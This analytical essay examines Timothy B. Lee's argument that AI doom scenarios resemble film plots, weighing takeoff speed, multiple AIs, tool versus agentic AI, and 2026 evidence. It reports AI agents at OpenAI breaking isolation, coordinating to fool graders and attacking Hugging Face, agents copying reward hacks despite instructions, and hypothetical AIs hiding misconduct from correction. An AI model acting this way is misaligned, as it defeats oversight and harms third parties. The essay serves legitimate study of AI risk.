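# Timothy B. Lee's argument that AI doom scenarios resemble Hollywood plots

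## What the essay claims and whom it answers

*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* is an essay by the American technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI, in early August 2024. It is about forecasts that advanced artificial intelligence will slip out of human control and then kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Lee calls the people who make these forecasts "doomers"; a more neutral name is AI-risk writers. He thinks their best-known stories are structured like film scripts, and that real history seldom unfolds that way.

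Lee published the essay sometime between 1 and 6 August 2024. He refers to a paper that Meta released in July 2024 as last month's, and a reader commenting under the essay linked to an NPR article of 6 August and described it as running "today".

Lee is a reporter with technical training. *About Timothy B. Lee* lists a master's degree in computer science from Princeton and jobs at the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica. According to *About Me*, he earned the degree in 2010 and founded Understanding AI in 2023. By its own count, Understanding AI has more than 390,000 subscribers. Lee doesn't regard AI as a fad. ChatGPT surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants had, and in 2023 he called the recent pace of progress "stunning".

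Lee covered self-driving cars for years, and the podcast Cognitive Revolution had him on as its expert on them in the same month as the essay. In the comments at Understanding AI, a reader compared forecasts of sudden superintelligence to the early optimism about driverless cars, when people saw engineers quickly solve the easiest 80 percent of the problem and assumed the last 20 percent would go as fast. Lee replied that his years covering the industry had "100 percent" coloured his thinking about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He recalled that in 2016 everyone in the industry wrongly expected widespread autonomy within about five years. He was still a little unsure why they had been wrong, but his best guess was that the world is complicated and the last few bugs almost always take longer than people think. Another reader blamed strict limits on road testing.

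The comparison is weaker than it seems, because driverless cars did arrive, though late. A commenter pointed out that people could already hail one in some American cities in 2024, and when Khan (2025) interviewed Lee the following May, Waymo was expanding to Austin. Missed deadlines are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but not to think that a technology will never arrive. Lee has also been surprised in the other direction, when ChatGPT came sooner than he expected.

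### The scenario under attack

Lee argues mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary that people still use in this debate. In Lee's telling, the story begins when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. That work includes AI research, so the system could design a slightly better version of itself, which could design one better still, and so on. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom thought that it could start even earlier, with a "seed AI" that is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research.

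The endpoint of the self-improvement loop is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AI-risk writers call the jump from roughly human level to superintelligence a fast takeoff if it takes minutes, days or a few months. Bostrom predicted that a fast takeoff would leave the leading system without serious rivals, and that it would then become a "singleton", his term for a single entity that gains control of the whole world. Harris, in a summary of the academic debate, names the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have also taken runaway self-improvement seriously.

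None of this explains why the machine would seek control. Part of the answer is that alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend, may be hard to achieve. The other part is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Wheatley (2024) illustrates this in *People are wrong on the internet, AI edition*. Someone who wants to end whaling needs a navy to sink the whaling ships, and someone who wants to own every stamp needs police to seize the private collections that aren't for sale. Power would help both of them, although their goals are unrelated.

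Lee also answers Holden Karnofsky, Dan Hendrycks and Gwern Branwen. By his summary, Karnofsky and Hendrycks imagine people creating billions of AI systems for all sorts of tasks and gradually losing control of them. Branwen argued in 2016 that agentic AI, which pursues goals over many steps and acts on its own, will drive out tool AI, which advises or computes while a human decides what to do. The term "instance" matters for Lee's reply to Bostrom. It means one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and memory, and a company with a popular chatbot runs a great many of them at once.

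### Bletchley Park and the argument from resemblance

The essay opens with *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's part in breaking the German Enigma codes during the Second World War. At the climax, Turing realises in a bar that the Germans may be repeating phrases such as "weather report" or "Heil Hitler" across many messages. A codebreaker who can guess part of a message's original text can use it to work out the settings that scrambled the message, a method called a known-plaintext attack. Turing races back to the hut that houses his codebreaking machine, the bombe, and breaks the codes in under three minutes.

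Lee found this silly, because cryptographers of the period understood known-plaintext attacks. Turing's real contributions were more sophisticated and would have been harder to film, and he and his colleagues spent months making decryption faster. Lee learned of a second distortion when he later visited the museum at Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers worked. In the film, about six mathematicians design, build and run the bombe. In fact, thousands of people worked at Bletchley, hundreds more built the machines at several factories, and by the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of bombes. Lee grants that Turing was important but argues that he could do what he did only because thousands of others were doing everything else.

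From there Lee turns to AI, and he is careful about what he is objecting to. Some people wave away AI risk because it sounds like science fiction, and Lee says this has always struck him as silly too: talking computers and self-driving cars were science fiction a generation ago. He has no quarrel with strange technology in a forecast. What bothers him is the plotting. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

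1. Stories of AI takeover share certain simplifications with films: few characters, simple plots, and a fate of the world that hangs on a handful of decisions.
2. Filmmakers simplify in order to entertain, and real events rarely run that way.
3. AI-risk writers offer their stories as predictions, so they can't plead entertainment.
4. Their stories are therefore probably wrong.

Lee's own wording of the conclusion is milder. He writes that the resemblance is "not a good sign".

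Lee finds four Hollywood simplifications in AI doom scenarios. The first is a sudden turning point, like Peter Parker's spider bite, at which an AI reaches AGI and takes off. The second is a single all-powerful character, a lone superintelligence that behaves like a comic-book villain. The third is machines with human ambitions, like HAL in *2001*. The fourth is the misunderstood genius, an AI whose insights are so advanced that ordinary people can't sensibly judge its advice.

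A scenario's resemblance to a film plot is limited evidence against it, because real events sometimes depend on a single moment. On 28 June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped the car close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war. Lee could fairly answer that the shots mattered only because of alliances and mobilisation plans that thousands of people had spent years putting in place, and historians still argue over whether another incident would have started the war. But he would then be conceding that slow preparation can lead to a sudden outcome.

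A case from physics illustrates the same point. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a different sceptic, recalls that Richard Feynman prevented an accident during the Manhattan Project by warning that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. A chain reaction in uranium dies out below a certain amount and density, but sustains itself above that threshold. Workers could have added uranium a little at a time for months without visible effect, then crossed the threshold in an afternoon. Whether AI research has a similar threshold depends on facts about AI research, not on whether thresholds make good films.

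Lee's own example partly undermines his argument. *The Imitation Game* gets the method, the staffing and the timing wrong, but the British did break Enigma. A story can badly oversimplify how something happened and still be right about the outcome. Wheatley, writing within days of Lee but without mentioning him, complains that people ask how an AI could possibly win, get an example, and then dismiss the danger because that example is far-fetched. He is thinking of a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI-risk writers, that an AI might design "diamondoid bacteria" and have a careless laboratory make them. Wheatley agrees that this sounds like the plot of a soft science-fiction film, but he doesn't think it matters much, since a capable and motivated system with a budget would have many other options. He doesn't worry about fast takeoff either. The danger he describes is unlike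 a Hollywood plot: an AI that behaves like the fossil fuel industry, useful and well defended by its lawyers while the harm builds up.

Others compared AI doom scenarios to films before Lee did, and the comparison has continued since his essay. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks for the view that existential dangers will not be sudden and will leave time to change course, but adds that "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" should not be dismissed out of hand. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, later said that the flourishes in that widely read forecast reminded him of a thriller. That is a fair remark about the prose. Any detailed account of a single path into the future will read something like a story and is unlikely to come true exactly as written, whether it ends in catastrophe or in nothing much.

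The resemblance can explain why a false forecast might persuade people. If a scenario feels natural because audiences have seen it so often, that feeling is no evidence for it. The same caution applies to optimists, because the expectation that the future will look a lot like the past is also easy to accept, and Lee concedes that his came partly from watching one industry miss its dates. "Hollywood" therefore seems best read as a label for four separate arguments: that self-improvement will be gradual, that many AI systems will check one another, that AI won't have ambitions of its own, and that people will be able to follow its advice well enough to stay in charge. Each needs evidence about AI, and any of them could fail without weakening the others.

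### How readers responded

The essay drew a long comment thread. One admiring reader, who had hosted meetups for the blog Astral Codex Ten and spent years around LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI-risk literature first appeared, said Lee had identified what finally drove them away. The most upvoted comment in a Tildes discussion of *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* came from someone who had expected the usual "it happened in a movie" dismissal and was pleased to find something more nuanced. The commenter didn't find the argument conclusive, however, because it doesn't fully address instrumental convergence or deliberate misuse by humans.

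Readers closer to AI safety were harsher. One wrote that the essay "largely argues with strawmen of AI risk arguments". This reader argued that recursive self-improvement becomes the dominant force only once the last few human bottlenecks are gone, so slow progress before then proves little, and that organisations that take humans out of the loop will beat those that don't. Another was surprised that Lee hadn't tried to rebut the detailed case that agentic systems are hard to keep aligned, find unwanted ways to hit their targets, and hide what they are doing if they expect correction, though the reader accepted that this case might be wrong.

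The straw-man charge is only partly fair. Lee quotes Bostrom at length and attacks a scenario that Bostrom did publish, though he overstates it a little. In the quoted passage, Bostrom says that self-improvement might run away "under some conditions", and Lee treats this as a flat prediction. It is also hard to say what a complete rebuttal would have to cover. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for a critic to answer. But the complaint about omission is fair, because the essay contains almost nothing on why alignment might fail or on AI systems that deceive their supervisors.

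Lee replied in the thread that he had dealt with instrumental convergence by denying that the conditions for it will arise. He doesn't expect AI systems to have "wide agentic powers", because people will prefer to keep them under fairly tight control. He said that strategic decisions rarely need to be quick, and that many of them involve trade-offs between values, which people will want to make themselves. This does address the objection, but it makes his argument depend almost entirely on a forecast about human behaviour, which his critics challenged. They pointed to companies that dump toxic waste to save money, and to a small movement that would welcome the replacement of humanity by machines. They argued that a few such people would be enough once the technology was cheap.

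Some of the disagreement was about how much doubt is enough to dismiss the risk. One critic thought the AI-risk arguments could well be 90 percent likely to prove a false alarm, but that the remaining 10 percent would still make AI about the most dangerous threat to humanity's survival. The critic said many others in AI safety held similar views. Another put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 percent and compared caution to insuring a house that probably won't burn down. These readers already agree that the scenarios are probably wrong, so arguing that point does little to answer them. Lee would need to show that the chance of disaster is tiny, and the scenarios' likeness to films can't show that. He told one commenter that he was "certainly not ruling anything out".

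No full-length reply by a prominent AI-risk writer has surfaced. The closest is a passage in *AI #76*, a weekly round-up from the same month by Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI risk. He was responding to a different objection of Lee's, that nobody could tell him what double-digit economic growth would physically look like. Mowshowitz answered that when technologies are smarter than the people forecasting them, it is foolish to try to pin down many of the details. He gave Lee credit for not treating the missing details as proof that nothing would happen. Elsewhere in the same issue, without referring to Lee, he described how humans could lose power without "foom" (slang for explosive self-improvement), a singleton or a war. In this scenario, AI systems become more capable and more competitive than people, those who put them in charge outcompete those who don't, and humans end up with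 neither the resources nor the power.

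## Sudden self-improvement and a single dominant AI

Lee first argues that recursive self-improvement has already begun, and that nothing dramatic happened when it did. He cites the paper Meta published with its language model Llama 3.1 in July 2024, in which he counted more than 30 places where Meta had used Llama-based models to filter out poor training data or produce good data. For example, Meta's engineers asked Llama 2 whether cleaned web pages met a written quality standard, and used Llama 3 to generate many practice dialogues for its own later training.

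Over the same period the human team grew. The Llama 2 paper credits around 170 people, while Lee counted 736 in the Llama 3.1 paper: 220 core contributors, 312 contributors and 204 others whom Meta thanked for their help. He thinks Bostrom did not foresee how big and complicated AI systems would become. Companies now create a leading model by gathering data, developing architectures and building huge computing clusters, rather than by designing it directly. As AI takes over some of these steps, people move to others, such as persuading experts to supply specialised data.

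Headcounts are a crude measure, since an acknowledgements list depends partly on whom a company chooses to thank. They show that automating part of the job didn't shrink the team in 2024, but not what will happen once AI can do nearly all of it. Lee expected coding agents to write 80, 90 or 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years. He saw no clear moment when they would take over from programmers, and he didn't think a takeover would necessarily bring a sudden rise in productivity, because AI would already be doing most of the work.

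### What happened by late 2026

Lee's forecast about code came true in under two years. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks that figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high. A new bottleneck also limited some of the gain, because people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

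It is harder to say how much faster the research itself was going. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still believed AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but was less confident than before because its tests no longer registered improvements. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, then spent 11 weeks investigating with access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses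 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

If the overall pace has doubled, the researchers themselves have probably sped up by much more than double. Cotra (2026) gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If AI is speeding up only the algorithms, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about tenfold, an estimate she calls very uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic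 employees 4x more productive* considers even a true fourfold speedup very unlikely.

This evidence supports Lee fairly well against Bostrom. AI's share of the code rose over more than a year, no single day was decisive, and people at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on. But Lee also expected each generation of technology to make the next only "a little bit easier" to create, and a doubling of the pace within about a year is a larger effect than that. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing for another year. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go but not the direction, which describes Lee's first argument well.

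### The last human bottlenecks

A smooth record so far doesn't answer the reader who told Lee that the last few human bottlenecks are what matter. A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law makes the disagreement easier to see. If AI does a share *p* of the work, and does that share *s* times faster than people would, the speedup of the whole job is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The first term in the denominator is the time people still need, and the second is the time AI needs. The table applies the formula to an imaginary project that would take people 100 weeks, with *s* set at 100. The numbers are illustrative, and neither Lee nor the reader proposed them.

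| Share of work automated | Speedup | Time the project takes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 5 | 21 weeks |
| 95% | about 17 | 6 weeks |
| 99% | about 50 | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 100 | 1 week |

Lee can point to the last column, which shows that AI has already saved 94 of the 100 weeks by the time it does 95 percent of the work, and that removing people altogether saves only five more. But the middle column shows that saving those last five weeks makes the project six times faster. The gap between 95 percent and full automation widens as AI gets faster. With *s* at 10,000, automating 95 percent of the work still gives a speedup of only about 20, because people limit the pace, while automating all of it gives 10,000. Long, gradual progress toward full automation could therefore end in a sudden jump in speed.

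*p* covers all the work, including deciding what to try and waiting for results, so it differs from the share of code that AI writes. With *s* at 100, automating only about half of the work doubles the overall pace. If that is roughly where Anthropic stood in October 2026, most of the possible speedup was still to come. But waiting for a training run also counts as work that AI hasn't sped up, so removing every human would not by itself bring *p* to 100 percent.

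### How long one round of improvement takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper that the research group Forethought published in August 2026, centers on waiting. Researchers often model self-improvement with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*, where *A* is the capability of AI, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. When *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially. When *r* is greater than 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The worry is about how capability would grow just before that date, though hardly anyone expects it to become literally infinite.

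The equation models improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because a new system can't help build the next until it is finished. The paper's term for the length of a cycle is generation time. If each cycle takes six months, only ten fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the additions are. A singularity requires cycles to shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, and the faster computers let it make the next doubling in one year, the next in half a year and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

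A singularity requires that the cycle times add up to a finite total and that the improvements add up without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. If the *n*th cycle takes time proportional to 1/*n*, there is no singularity even if capability multiplies by an astronomical factor each time. Cycle times proportional to 1/*n*^1.01 do produce one, even if every improvement is smaller than the last, as long as the improvements still add up without limit.

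In practice, cycles are unlikely to shrink close to zero. It takes decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, and months to design a better way to train a model. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. An explosion would therefore most likely be faster than exponential for a while, as machines replace people and the cycles shorten, then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and eventually level off.

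This supports Lee's claim that Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" makes no sense for systems that take months to train. It doesn't exclude a takeoff lasting a few months, which many AI-risk writers would still call fast, and it doesn't show that a slower one would be safe. If AI made research steadily ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even with no explosion in the mathematical sense. People living through a takeoff would also find it hard to tell whether it was heading for a singularity. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after looks like the start of one, but if the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, there would never be one.

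Speed also affects whether one AI could get far ahead of the others. A company three months behind the leader today is not far behind. If research ran ten times faster, those three months would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Lee's second argument, that there will be many superintelligent AIs, is therefore weaker if his first is wrong.

### Why Lee expects many superintelligent AIs

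Lee supports the second argument with an old riddle. If one man can dig a hole in 60 seconds, can 60 men dig it in one second? They can't, and Lee says something similar is true of computing power. A reader objected that the riddle is about the difficulty of coordinating people, so Lee explained the analogy in the comments. Each man with a shovel stands for a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models. The connections between GPUs can carry only so much data, which limits how many GPUs can contribute to a single instance of a model. A company with a vast data centre therefore can't use all of it to run one instance. To get full value from a new model, it has to run many instances, and Lee expects it to offer them to many customers. It would then be hard for any single instance to accumulate great power.

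The bandwidth limit is a good reason to expect many instances, but a much weaker reason to expect many owners. A company could set all its instances to work on its own projects, and the leading companies already use models internally that outsiders can't. They sell access mainly because they need revenue to pay for the data centres. A company that thought it was about to pull decisively ahead might stop selling it. Bostrom's singleton could also be a large group of instances acting together, rather than one instance that has outgrown the rest.

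Lee also supports the argument with an analogy to chess. The best software will beat any human player, but a human with her own copy of the software has a fair chance. Similarly, he writes, if a chatbot seemed to be taking over the world, people could ask another AI how to defend themselves. Some readers took him to mean that a human and an engine make a stronger team than an engine alone. One pointed out that this was true only for a while after the computer Deep Blue's victories in the 1990s. Lee replied that he meant only that the player can copy the engine's moves.

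He restated the argument in 2025 in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an Understanding AI review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gives a player who runs her own copy about 50/50 odds. He thinks people should be asking whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". He expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to match it within a few months.

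The 2025 version is better because it no longer assumes that the defenders have an identical copy. Without that assumption, the chess odds no longer apply, and even 50/50 odds wouldn't be reassuring. Lee is also optimistic because he expects a rogue AI to start with far fewer resources than governments and companies. Chess leaves out this difference, and Lee thinks it is a poor model of the world in other ways too.

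Relaying advice also takes time. One reader imagined a game in which each side has 30 seconds for all its moves. The engine answers in a fraction of a second, but the human loses on time because she has to read its suggestion and move the piece. Another reader replied with an army of 1,000 robots commanded by a man called Fred. If Fred only has to order his robots to take a hill, he hardly slows them down, but that works because he has handed over nearly everything to them. In a faster conflict, the defenders must let their own AI do more without asking, so they depend more on its loyalty.

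That loyalty is the weakest point in the argument. If the attacker and the defenders' AI are copies of one model, they may share the same fault. Lee answers that people will probably still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals through prompting or extra training, so some will help even if one "goes rogue". Yet in the same review he accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people won't be able to design AI models that predictably follow instructions. If they can't, they also can't be sure that the retrained copies will defend them. Self-improvement could make this worse, because an AI that helps build its successors could pass its faults on to all of them.

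### Whether instances stay separate

Lee noted in 2024 that each customer's instance of ChatGPT "operates separately from all the others". In July 2026 that kind of separation failed in a test at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking skills, intending to keep them fully isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One of them wrote in its private reasoning, "We've found other agents!" About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

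Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they wanted to fool the program that graded them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, not to take over anything. But they cooperated well, which bears on Lee's argument. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Some risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the group. More than one model took part, including an unreleased one, although all were running at the same company. By 11 July the vast majority of the agents then active on the message board had joined the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that instances will restrain one another.

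But the 1,200 were a small, unrepresentative minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched, and many of them found one another because they were already looking for ways to cheat. They believed that the grader would check how they had obtained each answer, and they put much of their effort into getting round that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put it in place. The agents also gained no lasting power. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, and activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. One of the investigators still called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It is good evidence that instances can combine against their makers' wishes, but it provides little evidence about whether such a group could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

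Instances can also pick up bad behavior from one another without any plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports this result from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty automatic test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade the agents to rig their code to pass and allowed them to stop and report the problem. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents who saw one in the record still copied it.

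Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This behaviour falls far short of a conspiracy to seize power. Every task involved code with one bad test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second problem. But about four-fifths of the agents in the study were instances of a single OpenAI model, and they tended to fail in the same way at the same time, so copies of one model can't be treated as independent safeguards.

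Some of the results support Lee. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30. One model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This suggests that the second-best AI, if a different company built it, would be a better adviser than another copy of the best. People would still have to know which model to trust, and that may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a different study in which an earlier version of Claude copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

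## Whether AI systems will have goals of their own

Someone could accept both of Lee's arguments against Bostrom and still expect humans to lose control of AI. Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks describe how that might happen with many AI systems and without a sudden takeoff or a singleton. Lee answers them with his third argument, that AI systems are not people and won't have human ambitions.

### How people might lose control gradually

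In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposes that a company builds an AI as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that the same amount used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, which could bring the total into the billions. The scenario does not require superintelligence. Karnofsky leaves the copies' motives for later posts.

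Karnofsky tells a fuller story in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. Companies first use AI for dull work such as customer service, and when it gives false or offensive answers they train it to behave better. Later, AI writes research papers and designs chips, and companies try open-ended orders such as "design a car that outsells the current ones". Some systems fake data or steal money to meet their targets. Companies train that behaviour away too, and reports of it become rare, but the systems may only have learned not to get caught. No company will slow down while its rivals keep going. AI goes on to write business plans, propose laws and manage fleets of drones, until it runs some companies and even countries outright. Karnofsky thinks the details are very unlikely to come true and that training might work as intended. He doesn't consider his case for worrying "anywhere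 near watertight".

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) puts more weight on competition. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its own "don't get caught breaking the law", the rival's AI will have more options, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. In this scenario, supervisors stop checking the AI's work after months without a mistake. Companies give AI control of bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because those that refuse fall behind. Eventually AI makes the decisions that chief executives and politicians make now.

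Lee's second argument does not rule out this scenario, because Hendrycks also expects many AI systems, and selection depends on the variation among them. Hendrycks's assumption about which traits will spread is easier to challenge. Customers do much of the selecting, and they would avoid an AI that cheated them if they could tell. Selfish systems should therefore spread mainly where the harm is hidden or falls on somebody other than the buyer. Such cases are common enough to worry about, but they cover a much narrower range than a general law of evolution would imply.

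### Whether these scenarios treat AI as a person

Lee thinks both scenarios rest on "a powerful intuition that advanced AI systems will be like people", with distinct personalities and traits such as greed and ambition. He finds the intuition natural, since until recently the only intelligent beings anyone knew were human, and films encourage it with characters like HAL and C-3PO.

This misdescribes what Karnofsky and Hendrycks wrote. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky says he does not expect AI systems to have dominance drives or to resent humans. He uses the word "aim" for what the chess computer Deep Blue did when it calculated which moves would lead to checkmate, and he doesn't think it desired checkmate the way people desire food. One of Hendrycks's examples of selfishness is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no ambitions but makes an ant climb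 a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Lee may be right about why such stories grip people, but the arguments don't depend on machines being human-like.

Lee's examples of existing systems are more useful. Waymo's driving software has almost no personality and can't make longer-term plans, because its state resets after every ride. Nobody worries that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will develop goals of its own. ChatGPT had something of a personality in 2024, but it started afresh with each conversation. Lee imagines a future science chatbot that helps design experiments, analyses the results and perhaps writes the code that runs laboratory robots, while a human researcher decides which experiments to run.

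The description of AlphaFold still fits specialised software, but the description of ChatGPT doesn't fit the agents of 2026 nearly as well. Some agents now add to their own memory and tools as they work, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats as a risk to monitor. Earlier experience can also affect how agents behave on later tasks. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty team record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

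A reset also erases less than Lee suggests. It clears the record of a conversation, but the next conversation runs on the same trained model, with whatever tendencies training gave it. Resets make it hard for a system to carry out a plan over months, but they don't stop it from having aims. Deep Blue started every game fresh and still aimed for checkmate each time.

Lee considers a chatbot telling its user that an experiment would go faster if they hacked into someone else's data centre. He sees no reason to give the chatbot the power to hack. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without permission. They could write and run code, and the barriers around them failed.

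### Tool AI against agentic AI

Lee's picture of the science chatbot is close to tool AI, a term that apparently goes back to Karnofsky in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also take it. He thought a tool would have no reason to trick anyone.

Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016 that he has since expanded. His first argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the software can never make the program more than twice as fast. The overseer also gets worse at the job. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, human partners were losing games by about 2007 through errors as trivial as a misclick. Customers also want results more than advice, and would rather arrive at their destination than receive directions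 to it. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each problem, and when to consult outside memory or run an experiment. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its Go program, to predict the moves in records of human games. AlphaGo then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can limit itself to answering.

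This second argument proves less than it seems to, and it is easier to answer than the economic one. Choosing which part of a picture to examine is an action in Branwen's sense, but it is hardly a goal concerning the outside world. AlphaGo became superhuman by acting, and Lee can still cite it as a system that nobody fears, because its goals are limited to the game.

Lee replies that Branwen confuses tactical decisions with strategic ones. A car that asked permission for every turn of the wheel would be useless, but a passenger can easily choose the destination. Waymo's software will sometimes cross a double yellow line to pass a parked vehicle, and Lee calls this agentic in a limited sense. But people at Waymo, or more traditional software, decide which customers to pick up and what to charge. He expects the same division elsewhere, since strategic decisions are seldom urgent and often depend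 on values.

Readers disputed this in the comments at Understanding AI. One wrote that "a human CEO would be a huge bottleneck", because the person at the top has the most information to absorb and would gain the most from an AI that adjusted every part of a strategy as news arrived. The same reader thought this was also true of a general in a war. Another said that promises to keep humans in control of weapons were already breaking down in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and that countries fighting for survival would drop the remaining limits. This reader compared the choice to industrialisation, which one or two countries began and others had to adopt or be dominated.

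Lee answered that intelligence is distinct from greed and ambition. He thought assistants far more intelligent than people in many ways could be "totally content to play a supporting role in our lives", answering a question and then going back to standby. He said regulation might limit systems with human-like traits if people began to build them, though he thought that was a long way off. One reader doubted that any rule would stop someone curious enough once the technology was cheap.

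The Ukrainian example supports Lee's argument more than his critic realised. A drone that finds its own target after losing contact is making a tactical decision, while commanders still choose the campaign. But the example also shows that the line between tactics and strategy shifts. As speed becomes more important, people delegate slightly larger decisions, and an executive who approves whatever the software recommends is no longer really making the decisions. Company boards already delegate many decisions about values to managers they trust.

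A more basic problem is that an AI can do serious harm while deciding only tactics. Cold Takes gives the example of an assistant with a web browser and some authority to spend money, whose user asks for a great TV at a great price. The user has made the strategic decision, but the assistant could still lie to a seller or exploit a security flaw as a tactic. Karnofsky expects companies to notice and stop anything so crude, but he worries about versions they don't notice. Lee's distinction limits what people authorise AI systems to do, and it would protect people only if the systems stayed within those limits.

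### Whether a superhuman AI could explain itself

People can keep making the strategic decisions only if they understand the advice AI systems give them. Some AI-risk writers doubt that they will, in which case a human veto would only make the results worse. Lee compares this view to the film cliché of the misunderstood genius. In *The Imitation Game*, Turing spends much of his time defending an expensive machine against people who think it will never work. The real Turing explained the bombe to his superiors, taught his methods to other mathematicians, and had to make the machine simple enough for hundreds of women to learn to operate. Lee concludes that people could reasonably expect a superhuman AI to explain its recommendations too.

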